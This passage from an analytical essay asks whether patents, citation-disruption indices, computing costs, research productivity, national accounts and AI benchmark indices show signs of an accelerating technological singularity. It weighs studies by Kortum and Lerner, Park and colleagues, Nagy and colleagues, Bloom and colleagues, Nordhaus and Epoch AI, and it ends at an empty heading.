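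Charts of recent patents can be misleading. If an analyst sorts published applications by filing date in December 2026, invention seems to have fallen sharply because almost everything filed after June 2025 has not yet been published. Sorting by grant date avoids this gap, but then invention can seem to have increased in a year when the patent office only hired more examiners. The United States published only granted patents until late 2000, which complicates counts of its earlier applications.

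Patents don't cover every advance, because nobody can patent a mathematical theorem as such and companies keep many inventions secret. This secrecy is a serious obstacle to identifying a singularity driven by AI, because a company that found a much better way to train models might prefer not to disclose it in a patent.

### The surge of the 1980s

From 1900 until the mid-1980s, American inventors filed between 40,000 and 80,000 patent applications a year. By 1995 they were filing over 120,000. The increase is a clear structural break on a logarithmic chart, and someone looking for a singularity in 1995 could have taken it for one. In *What Is Behind the Recent Surge in Patenting?* (1999), the economists Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner looked for the cause by deriving a different prediction from each possible explanation.

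| Explanation | What should follow | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Law: a new appeals court, set up in 1982, favoured patent holders | Foreigners also file much more in the United States, while Americans file no more abroad | Americans filed more abroad as well |
| Invention: a few new technologies, such as biotechnology and software, were unusually fertile | The rise is concentrated in those technologies | The rise was widespread |
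| Influence: large firms had bent the system in their favour | Firms that already held many patents account for the rise | Newer and smaller patent holders gained ground |
| Management: companies ran their research better and aimed it at applied problems | The rise appears in most technologies and in most countries where Americans file | This fitted |

Kortum and Lerner concluded that better management had mostly caused the surge in patenting, but they had no direct measure of management and reached this conclusion largely by ruling out other explanations. Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis later studied the semiconductor industry, where patents per dollar of research roughly doubled in a decade. Managers told them that companies were building up patents as bargaining chips for disputes with rivals. The law does seem to have mattered in that industry, and much of the extra patenting came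 from a change in what companies chose to protect.

Each explanation predicted a rise in total patents, so only a breakdown by country, technology and firm could distinguish between them. Anyone who sees patents jump in 2027 will need the same kind of breakdown, which makes the method more useful than the conclusion.

The growth of patenting has slowed worldwide. According to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, inventors filed about 1.6 million applications in 2004, 2.7 million in 2014 and 3.7 million in 2024. The number rose by nearly the same amount in each decade, so annual growth fell from about 5.4 to 3.2 per cent. Policy also affects these figures. Applications worldwide fell by 3 per cent in 2019 because they fell by 9 per cent in China, after the authorities began to discourage low-quality ones.

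AI patents have grown much faster. The *AI Index Report 2025* counts 3,833 grants in 2010 and 122,511 in 2023, an average increase of about 31 per cent a year, or a doubling roughly every two and a half years. The increase in the final year was 29.6 per cent, so the growth rate was not rising. About 70 per cent of the 2023 grants went to applicants in China, so China's patent policy strongly affects the total.

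### Has innovation per head been falling since 1873?

In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, published *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*. He counted more than 7,000 events listed in a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The ratio peaked around 1873 and by 2005 had dropped to about seven events per billion people a year, the same as in 1600. His other measure, American patents per person, peaked in 1915.

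The total number of events rose even as the ratio fell. The world had roughly 0.55 billion people in 1600 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so seven events a year per billion people means about four a year in 1600 and 45 in 2005. Whether that is a decline depends on the measure. The total measures how fast technology changes, while the ratio measures how much each person contributes, which would rise if AI multiplied people's efforts.

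The futurist John Smart replied that much innovation now happens inside machines, where people who compile histories do not notice it. That may be true, but if so, no list of events could count as evidence against acceleration. A simpler objection, which also applies to Modis' milestones, is that it is too early to judge recent events.

The 1915 peak in Huebner's patent series has since been passed. In 1915 the United States granted about 43,000 patents, or 0.43 for every thousand inhabitants. In 2019 it granted about 167,000 to its own residents alone, or 0.51 per thousand. But the later figure also includes patents obtained as bargaining chips, the kind Hall and Ziedonis describe, so it hardly shows that Americans have become more inventive.

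### Disruption and missing references

Citations offer a way to weigh papers instead of merely counting them. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index, or CD index, in 2017. The idea is that a disruptive work makes its predecessors unnecessary, so people who cite it stop citing what it was built on. Take all later works, usually over five years, that cite a paper or its references. If *i* of them cite only the paper, *j* cite both and *k* cite only the references, the index is

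D = (i − j) / (i + j + k).

The score runs from −1, when everyone who cites the paper also cites its references, to 1, when nobody cites the references. A made-up example shows how the score works and how it can go wrong.

| Case | i | j | k | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
| The database lacks the paper's reference list | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Later authors cite more older work | 2 | 5 | 6 | −0.23 |

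The paper is the same in all three cases. In the second, the database does not record that two of the later works also cite the paper's references, and it omits the other three works. In the third, seven later authors cite the paper as before, but their reference lists are longer.

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023). Between 1945 and 2010, the average for papers fell by 92 per cent in the social sciences and by almost 100 per cent in the physical sciences. The average for patents fell by 79 to 92 per cent between 1980 and 2010, depending on the technology. However, the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the number of papers published each year grew greatly, which lowered the average. The decline therefore does not mean that discovery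 had stopped.

Vincent Holst and colleagues showed in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that the second case in the table occurs throughout the data. Many works had no recorded references and so automatically scored 1, although most of them did have references in the original documents. A plotting error had left these works out of the published charts, but they remained in the averages. Old records are more often incomplete, so the share of such works shrinks over time, which lowers the average.

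The effect can be large. Suppose works with complete records always average 0.02. If 40 per cent of all works lack references in the first year, the overall average is 0.41. If only 5 per cent lack them in the last year, it is 0.07. The index falls by 83 per cent solely because fewer works lack references.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remains when they exclude works without references, even in the data set that their critics prefer. They added that this data set has nearly three times as many papers without references as their own. A smaller decline may well be real, but the dramatic percentages are no longer reliable. Two other biases also make the decline look larger. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, which lowers the index, as in the third case. Jeffrey Macher and colleagues found that the patent data left out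 references to pre-1976 patents, which made early patents look more disruptive than they were.

Papers written with AI could reverse the bias. Invented or omitted references can't be matched to records in a database, so careless citation would raise the disruption index. A large number of carelessly cited papers might then be mistaken for a revolution.

### Breakthroughs in the wording of patents

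In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the texts of American patents since 1840 instead of using citations. A patent scores highly if its wording is unlike that of earlier patents but like that of later ones, as one would expect of an invention that opened a new field. The score is the similarity to later patents divided by the similarity to earlier ones, so a patent with similarities of 0.15 and 0.05 scores 3. Rare words count for more than common ones, and a word that was new at the time counts as rare even if it later became common.

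Kelly and colleagues classed the top tenth of patents as breakthroughs and counted them per head of population. The count rises in three waves. Electricity and transport dominated the first, in the 1880s. Chemicals and electricity dominated the second, in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications have dominated the third, since the 1980s. This pattern matches neither Huebner's long decline nor Kurzweil's steady acceleration.

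The measure has limits. Kelly and colleagues subtracted each year's average score before picking the breakthroughs, to correct for changes in language. This also removes any improvement that all patents of a year share. An ordinary patent can score highly because it uses a word that later becomes fashionable. The score also needs five or ten years of later patents, so nobody can apply it to the inventions of 2026 before 2031. By then, language models may have written much of the text, and patents could resemble one another because the same software drafted them.

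### Counting verified advances

Counts of papers and patents can accelerate while the rate of discovery stays the same. Suppose researchers in a field publish 1,000 papers in one year, 1,500 in the next and 3,000 in the third, so that growth rises from 50 to 100 per cent. If 200 papers each year survive checking and add something new, the field is advancing no faster. Counts can also fall while discovery speeds up, since one general theorem can replace fifty papers on special cases.

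A better series would count verified advances per researcher. If its growth rate kept rising in several fields that check results in different ways, that would be evidence for a singularity. Mathematics alone would not be enough, because a computer can check a proof in hours while biologists need months to repeat an experiment. The count should also record how much computing went into the results. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that the existence proof would have been finished by the 1990s "if there had been ten Balabans", referring to the physicist whose methods the proof extends. Getting ten times the results from ten times the effort does not show that research has become more productive.

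Faster uptake of new results would be a different kind of evidence. The time between a result and the next one that depends on it is the generation time in Ord's sense, and a finite-time singularity requires it to shrink towards zero. But the average wait for recent work will always look short, because uses that have not happened yet cannot be counted. The same cutoff affects the gaps between milestones. A fairer measure is the share of each year's verified results that other people have used within twelve months.

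It would count against a singularity if verified advances per researcher stayed flat while most researchers used AI, or if the gains remained confined to fields where a machine can check the results. A fall in the share of results that others use within a year, as more go unread, would also count against it. The surviving October manuscripts will be twelve months old in October 2027.

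## Technology performance, research effort and economic growth

One can measure directly how well some technologies work, which a count of documents cannot show. Engineers and historians have recorded how many calculations machines do per second, how much data devices store, and what both cost. Some of these records go back to the nineteenth century.

### The bend in the computing curve

Kurzweil's best-known chart plots how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy, from the mechanical calculators of 1900 through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to modern chips. On a logarithmic scale the points bend upwards. Kurzweil put the doubling time at three years early in the twentieth century, two years around 1960 and one year around 2000, and called the shape a double exponential. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray described a similar bend, with a doubling time of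 seven years before the transistor and 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985. Gray's early figure is more than twice Kurzweil's, so they disagree about how much progress accelerated.

Neither man tested whether steady growth with some scatter could have produced the bend. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) did so in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, using six series that cover data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, each measured with and without taking cost into account. Five begin in the nineteenth century. Each series contains only results better than all earlier ones.

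Nagy and colleagues fitted a family of curves in which a single parameter determines whether growth is slower than exponential, exponential or hyperbolic. They allowed errors in neighbouring years to be correlated, because a technology that is ahead of the trend one year is usually still ahead the next. Treating such points as independent would exaggerate the evidence for a departure from exponential growth. In all six series they could reject a plain exponential, and the best fit was a hyperbola.

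In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero at the singularity. That amount is about 0.69 times *e*, the constant that measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the level. If *e* were 0.05 and the doubling time were now two years, it would shrink by about 13 days a year and reach zero in 58 years. Nagy and colleagues estimated a singularity date for each real series, but the margins of error were too wide for the dates to be meaningful.

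A line with one structural break scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and Kurzweil's double exponential scored worse in four. The differences were too small to choose among these three shapes, and only the plain exponential clearly failed.

This is good evidence that computing has accelerated over a century or more, but not that it is still accelerating. If the broken line is right, the growth rate rose once, perhaps when electronics replaced gears, and has been steady since. In 2007 the economist William Nordhaus dated such a break in the growth of computing speed to around the Second World War. If the hyperbola is right, doubling times should have kept shrinking after 2011.

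The later data I would trust most for this comparison are not a continuation of the six series, but they point the other way.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) reports that the speed of the fastest supercomputers grew by 82 per cent a year between 2007 and 2016, doubling every 14 months. The record on the Top500 list, a twice-yearly ranking of these machines, then grew more slowly, from 93 quadrillion calculations a second in June 2016 to 1.74 quintillion in November 2024. That is 42 per cent a year, or a doubling every two years. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the calculations per second a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years, whereas Kurzweil's curve would suggest a doubling every year.

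The slowdown depends partly on what one measures. Chip makers increasingly design for the less precise arithmetic that AI needs. On a test that allows such arithmetic, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku passed a quintillion calculations a second in 2020, two years before any machine on the Top500 list did so at full precision.

### Slower technologies

Computing is also unrepresentative of technology in general, because people chose to study it for its rapid improvement. In 2013 Nagy and three colleagues extended their work to 62 technologies, including chemicals and energy, and tested how well several formulas predicted costs that had not been used to fit them. The best formula related cost to the industry's total production to date. A formula in which cost fell exponentially over time did almost as well.

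Technologies improve at very different rates. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond reported in 2016 that the cost of solar panels had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, while coal cost roughly as much, after inflation, as in 1890. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, point out that commercial airliners have improved little for decades.

A fast-improving technology raises overall growth only in proportion to its share of the economy. If it accounts for 2 per cent of spending and improves by 10 per cent a year, it adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. For growth to accelerate, people have to spend a rising share of their money on the fast-improving goods. Nordhaus checked this for 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929 and found that categories with rapidly falling prices tended slightly to lose share, which lowered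 overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

### The rising cost of steady progress

A technology can improve at a steady rate while the research effort behind it changes greatly. Research productivity is the technology's growth rate divided by that effort. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined effort as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

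| What improved | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 7–11 years |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 3.7–7.2% | 10–19 years |
| Years of life saved, cancer | 1975–2006 | 0.6–5.7% | 12–116 years |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 14 years |

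The ranges come from different ways of counting research. For the two diseases, for instance, Bloom and colleagues counted either scientific papers or clinical trials, and the choice changes the cancer estimate almost tenfold.

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout the period, but by the end, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If growth were proportional to research effort, a workforce the size of 1971's would now raise the number by only about 2 per cent a year.

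The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) that falling research productivity should have been expected. Had productivity stayed constant, 18 times as many researchers would have produced nine doublings a year, improving chips about 500-fold annually. On this view, research normally requires rapidly growing effort to sustain steady growth, rather than this being a sign of decline.

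Falling research productivity does not rule out an intelligence explosion. While growth is steady, the returns parameter *r* equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips, *r* is about 5 (about 35 per cent divided by 6.8 per cent). For the US economy, the estimates of Bloom and colleagues imply an *r* of about 0.3. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, even though the returns to research were much higher in chips. Even an *r* of 5 would cause an explosion only if chips could do all the work of improving chips, including running the factories and experiments.

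Cowen and Southwood accept that research productivity has fallen but doubt that it fell so fast, since researchers' wages have not fallen with it. Many people counted as researchers now spend much of their time on teaching and administration, and others adapt known ideas to a firm's products. The comparison also leaves out new fields, such as running a social network, because there are no figures for them from the 1960s. This last objection applies to individual technologies but not to the whole economy, whose productivity should include any gains from new fields.

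### Linear progress

Bloom and colleagues found that growing research effort still produced roughly exponential growth. Chollet saw only linear progress in the fields he knew. He tried to explain why progress had not sped up even though, by his estimate, the number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years during the twentieth century.

In Chollet's simulation, a field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random difficulty between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each has 100 units of effort to spend on the most valuable discoveries still within reach. On average, the first researcher scores 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that a researcher's impact declines exponentially, so exponentially growing effort is needed to offset the decline.

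These three numbers do not decline exponentially, because the ratio between successive numbers is not constant. The second researcher's figure is 39 per cent of the first's, but the third's is 79 per cent of the second's. The simulation also assumes a finite stock of discoveries, which guarantees that progress eventually stops. Chollet allows for new fields that open up new stocks, but he assumes that each new field matters less than the one before. Progress is then linear only if the growth in effort exactly cancels the growth in difficulty, and he gives no reason why it should.

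Whether growth looks exponential or linear also depends on the unit. Chollet wrote that computers had become a million times faster since 1960, while our knowledge of algorithms was only a few times better. A million-fold gain is about 20 doublings. Someone who experiences each doubling as an equal step would call steady exponential growth linear.

He applies the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself. Each discovery helps it make the next one faster but adds less to its intelligence than the one before, so progress fades out. He concedes that if enough large discoveries remain, growth could look exponential at first. Anyone worried about an intelligence explosion would want to know how long that first stage lasts, but his model has no data with which to estimate it.

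### A survey of slowing measures

Cowen and Southwood reviewed a much wider range of evidence, including economic statistics, patents, crop yields and life expectancy, and concluded that scientific progress had probably slowed. They consider total factor productivity the best economic measure. Its growth is the part of output growth left after subtracting the contributions of additional labour, capital and land. In the United States, total factor productivity grew by well over 2 per cent a year from 1919 to 1948 and by about 2 per cent a year until 1973. Growth then averaged about 0.5 per cent until 1995. It revived into the early 2000s, then fell below 1 per cent again.

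Total world output rose from under $10 trillion in 1965 to over $80 trillion, growing at 3 to 4 per cent a year, faster than in earlier centuries. Much of that growth came from countries such as China and India adopting existing technology. It shows that technology is spreading, but not that researchers are inventing it faster.

Total factor productivity is an imperfect measure of invention. If a new painkiller lets more people go to work, statisticians record more labour rather than better technology, and if a hospital buys better instruments, they may record more capital. Such errors would distort the trend only if they had grown over time. Cowen and Southwood think this may have happened, but not by enough to explain the slowdown. Their data end before generative AI spread, so they can't be used to tell whether it has changed the trend.

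### How cheap information could speed up an economy

In theory, a slow-growing economy could start to accelerate without any change in the rate of invention. In Nordhaus's model, firms produce with labour, which hardly grows, and "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves quickly. Whether growth accelerates depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms shift towards an input when it becomes cheaper.

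Suppose the price of information falls by 10 per cent relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 14 per cent more information per worker and spend nearly 3 per cent more on it. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use about 9 per cent more and spend 2 per cent less. If the price keeps falling like this every year, information eventually accounts for nearly all spending in the first case and almost none in the second.

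Let α be capital's share of income, *h* the rate at which information capital improves, *k* the growth in its quantity and *n* the growth of labour. Output then grows at

g = α(h + k) + (1 − α)n.

When the elasticity is above 1, α rises towards 1, and slow-growing labour has less and less weight in the sum. The quantity of capital also starts to grow faster, because people invest a fixed share of output in it. If *h* is 10 per cent and nearly all production comes from information capital, each unit of that capital produces 10 per cent more every year. Investment per unit of capital therefore also rises by 10 per cent a year, and so does *k*. Economic growth accelerates even though technology improves at a constant rate.

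With an elasticity of 1.25 and an *h* of 10 per cent, growth in Nordhaus's simulation remains modest for decades, then exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also soar because output becomes enormous, even though labour receives only a tiny share of it. Output follows roughly a double exponential, so it stays finite at every date. Nordhaus therefore defines the singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year, which his simulation reaches when capital receives about 80 per cent of income.

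If the elasticity is below 1, capital's share shrinks towards zero and economic growth slows to the growth rate of labour. People still need food, energy and materials, however fast computers improve.

### Nordhaus's tests

The model predicts what should happen in the national accounts as a singularity approaches. The table includes the tests from the 2017 paper and two more, on capital prices and wages, from an earlier draft, Nordhaus (2015). All the data are from the United States.

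| Quantity | Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | About 1, too close to call | None |
| Growth of total factor productivity | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | None |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years |
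| Capital per unit of output | Rising ever faster | Slowly falling | None |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | About 5% in 1960, 10% in 2012 | Over 100 years away |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rising, if statistics miss gains in computing | No broad rise | None |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falling ever faster | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | None |
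| Real wages | Rising ever faster | Grew 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | None |

Only two of the eight signs point towards a singularity, and the projected date for both is about a century away. These dates assume that the past trend continues in a straight line or at a constant rate, although under the theory being tested it should speed up. The dates are more useful as a measure of how far the economy was from Nordhaus's threshold than as forecasts.

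### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes labour productivity, or output per hour worked, every quarter. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first reported annualised productivity growth of 4.9 per cent for the third quarter of 2025. Economists attributed the rise to slow hiring and investment in AI, according to ColoradoBiz's *US third quarter productivity growth unrevised*. BLS initially reported growth of 0.3 per cent for the first quarter of 2026. Growth was 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

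These quarterly figures can show an acceleration or a collapse, depending on the quarter chosen. Growth over whole years is steadier, and has slowed. Productivity grew by 3.2 per cent in 2024 and 2.3 per cent in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), and by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

Over a longer period, growth has risen, averaging 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019 compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. The doubling time has therefore fallen from 47 years to 32. Chance could explain the rise. If growth in a single year typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points, the averages of a seven-year and a twelve-year period will typically differ by about 0.7 points even if the underlying rate has not changed. Revisions also affect the comparison. In March, BLS lowered its estimates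 of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which helped to raise the average since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent.

An observer who knew the old rate and accepted a 5 per cent chance each of a false alarm and a miss would need about 24 years to detect a rise from 2 to 3 per cent, given the same scatter. A rise to 5 per cent would take about three years to detect, and a rise to 20 per cent would be obvious within a year.

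Capital's share of output gives Nordhaus's hypothesis more support. The Tribune reports that workers received 53.0 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47 per cent for capital. At the pace Nordhaus measured, capital's share would reach his threshold of 80 per cent in about 70 years, around 2096. But this share also includes monopoly profits and depreciation, so it can rise without machines replacing workers.

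Investment has shifted sharply towards information technology. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. The growth figure overstates their effect on the American economy because the country imports much of the equipment, and imports are subtracted when calculating output. Computers become obsolete within a few years, so heavy investment raises information technology's share of the total capital stock only slowly.

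Wages still do not meet the test from Nordhaus's model, in which workers' share of income falls but their pay grows ever faster. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than half as fast as productivity. In the year to the second quarter, pay had fallen by 0.1 per cent, according to BLS.

### Why growth might be late to show a singularity

New technology can take decades to affect productivity. American factories began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines. Cowen and Southwood cite estimates that countries took an average of 130 years to adopt the spindle, 46 to adopt the telegraph and six to adopt the internet. If AI spreads as fast as the internet did, the delay should be years rather than generations, though firms may need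 longer to reorganise their work around AI than to start using it.

Another possibility is that the statistics miss the gains. National accounts value a free search or map at its price, which is zero. In the 2015 draft, Nordhaus tried to estimate the missing value by assuming that 245 million American adults spend half an hour a day on the internet for pleasure, and that each hour is worth $9 more to them than what they did before. These assumptions give about $400 billion a year, or about 2 per cent of output in 2015. (The draft gives $135 billion, apparently because of an extra division by three.) If the value grew from nothing in twenty years, the accounts missed about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year.

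That is far too little to hide a singularity. Cowen and Southwood add that countries with small technology industries had similar slowdowns, and that statisticians undercounted earlier inventions too. For example, the price of penicillin never reflected the value of the lives it saved. Free services would hide an acceleration only if the undercount had grown rapidly.

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that growth could stay ordinary until machines do almost every task. In the strictest version of Tadepalli's model of research, no task can replace another. If machines do a fraction *f* of the tasks at no cost, output is then 1/(1 − *f*) times what it would be without them, so the gain from automating one more percentage point increases with the share already automated.

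| Tasks already automated | Rise in output from one more point |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 95% | 25% |
| 98% | 100% |

If firms automated one percentage point of tasks a year, growth would look normal for decades and then explode, even though automation never sped up. Nordhaus makes a similar point with aircraft, where cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot and removing the last pilot makes it infinite. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have argued that people may also invent new tasks as fast as machines take over the old ones. In that case, the economy would never reach the last row of the table.

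Ordinary economic growth is strong evidence against the claim that an economic singularity began in 2026, but only weak evidence against a singularity in 2045.

Hanson, who expects a jump to a much faster growth mode, criticised the model in *Failed Singularity Model* (2015). He noted that most of the model's predictions had the wrong sign and that the best estimates of the elasticity were below 1, which would rule out the mechanism. He added that many other models of a singularity are possible, and challenged readers to find a simple one that fits the data better. The failed tests are thus evidence against one route to a singularity, the one Nordhaus modelled. Technology in his model improves at a fixed rate whatever happens to the economy, so the model leaves out the research feedback that Good described.

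Commenters on *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* also objected that the tests rely on a few decades of data and on strong assumptions about how technology works. One still thought that the long stagnation should make forecasts 20 to 40 years later than Roodman's curve, since periods of slow growth tend to persist.

### What to look for in each kind of data

The observations that would separate a singularity from ordinary progress differ between technology, research and the economy.

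| Data | Would support a singularity | Would count against one |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | Doubling times keep shrinking in many unrelated technologies, such as batteries, drugs and construction | Doubling times stay level or lengthen, or shrink only in computing |
| Research effort | Technology improves ever faster while effort, including the computing that AI researchers and AI systems use, grows no faster than before | Steady improvement takes ever more researchers and computing |
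| Economic growth | Productivity growth exceeds 5 per cent a year for at least three years, in several countries, and keeps rising | Growth stays near 2 per cent after firms have automated most existing tasks |

Research effort is now harder to measure than technology performance or economic growth. Bloom and colleagues could estimate the number of researchers from research spending because people did the research. When a laboratory spends the same money on computing for AI systems, nobody knows how many human researchers that computing is equivalent to.

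## What measures of AI capability show

Research effort may be hard to count, but anyone with access to an AI system can test it. Most tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with checkable answers. Well over a hundred models have been tested on them since late 2021, a denser record than most technologies have. But Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means that the best models get nearly everything right and scores have little room left to rise.

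### Why a score can leap while ability rises steadily

A benchmark can go from almost unsolved to almost solved in a year without any acceleration. Let C be a model's ability, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α its steepness. The steepness is high if the questions are all about equally hard, because a model that can solve one of them can then solve most of the others. The expected share of correct answers is

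1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

Suppose α is 0.3 and ability rises by seven points every six months.

| Month | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14 | 1.5% | |
| 6 | −7 | 11% | 9 |
| 12 | 0 | 50% | 39 |
| 18 | 7 | 89% | 39 |
| 24 | 14 | 98.5% | 9 |

Ability rises at a constant pace throughout, but the score barely moves at first, gains 78 percentage points within a year and then stalls. Going from 10 to 90 per cent takes 4.4/α points of ability, where α is the steepness of the benchmark. Here that is 14.6 points, or about a year's progress. On a benchmark twice as steep, it would take about six months at the same pace. Fast saturation can therefore mean that progress is fast or that the questions are similar. To show acceleration, one would have to find two equally steep benchmarks and show that models went from 10 to 90 per cent in less time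 on the newer one.

Two mathematics tests illustrate the problem. OTIS Mock AIME is a practice paper for an American school competition, and the first three tiers of FrontierMath are much harder. Epoch AI's data include these scores:

| Model | Released | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 7% | 1% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 91% | 27% |

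On the competition paper, progress across three models seems to have slowed sharply after December 2024, from a gain of 66 points in six months to a gain of 18 in almost eight. On FrontierMath, progress across the same models over the same period seems to have sped up, from a gain of 8 points to a gain of 18. The trends differ because few competition questions remained that the models could not answer, while they were just beginning to solve the harder FrontierMath problems.

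### Joining benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch AI collects models' benchmark results (1,123 results from 147 models and 39 benchmarks in one edition) and uses the formula above to find the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit them.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the early model Llama 2-7B scores 17 per cent and GPT-4 scores 92 per cent, which is too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish GPT-4 from much better models. On the harder Mock AIME, GPT-4 scores 1 per cent and GPT-5 scores 91 per cent. Because GPT-4 has scores on both tests, it links Llama 2-7B to GPT-5, and dozens of other models and benchmarks provide similar links.

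The formula determines only differences in ability, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable. The index behaves like a logarithmic scale because, on any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, which is 1.35 if α is 0.3. A constant gain in points per year therefore means exponential growth in those odds, and a steepening trend line means acceleration.

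On this scale, the three models in the table score about 130, 141 and 150. The gains in ability, 11 points and then 9, are far more even than the gains on either test.

### The break of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* searches for a structural break in the index. It covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates, fitted two lines that met at each date and kept the pair with the smallest squared errors. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. Before that date, the record rose by 8.3 points a year, compared with 15.5 points a year afterwards, an increase that Epoch AI rounds to 90 per cent.

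The evidence for some acceleration is fairly good, but the size of the acceleration is uncertain. The broken line scores 3.4 points better than a single line on the Bayesian information criterion, which makes the data about six times as likely under a break. It also scored better in about 80 per cent of the random samples that Epoch AI drew from the 17 records. The 90 per cent interval is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Epoch AI picked the best of 5,000 dates for the break, so the true odds are probably lower than six to one. The result also depends heavily on a few early models with uncertain scores. GPT-4's score of 125.8, for instance, has an interval from 115 to 133.

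This analysis compared a line with a single break only with a straight line, so it did not test whether the growth rate had risen smoothly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than that.

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a harder test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* It fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability. It first fitted each curve to the early models only and used it to predict the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the procedure.

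| Measure | Sign of acceleration since 2023 |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Strong |
| METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Strong |
| Index of several mathematics benchmarks | Strong |
| WeirdML V2, programming with five attempts and no outside tools | None |

On the first three measures, two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, described progress best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not say exactly how growth had changed.

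The best-fitting break date, April 2024, may fall five months before the first reasoning model came out because reasoning models started at a higher level. On Epoch AI's later trend lines, they began in September 2024 at 137.3, when the line for ordinary models stood at 132.6. That gap of almost five points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. A fit made of two lines that have to meet cannot show a sudden jump, so a jump in the data leads to a steeper second line or an earlier break.

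WeirdML may show no acceleration because companies have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to reliably detect a change in the trend. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check and which companies can use in large numbers to train models. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

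### Has the rate risen again since?

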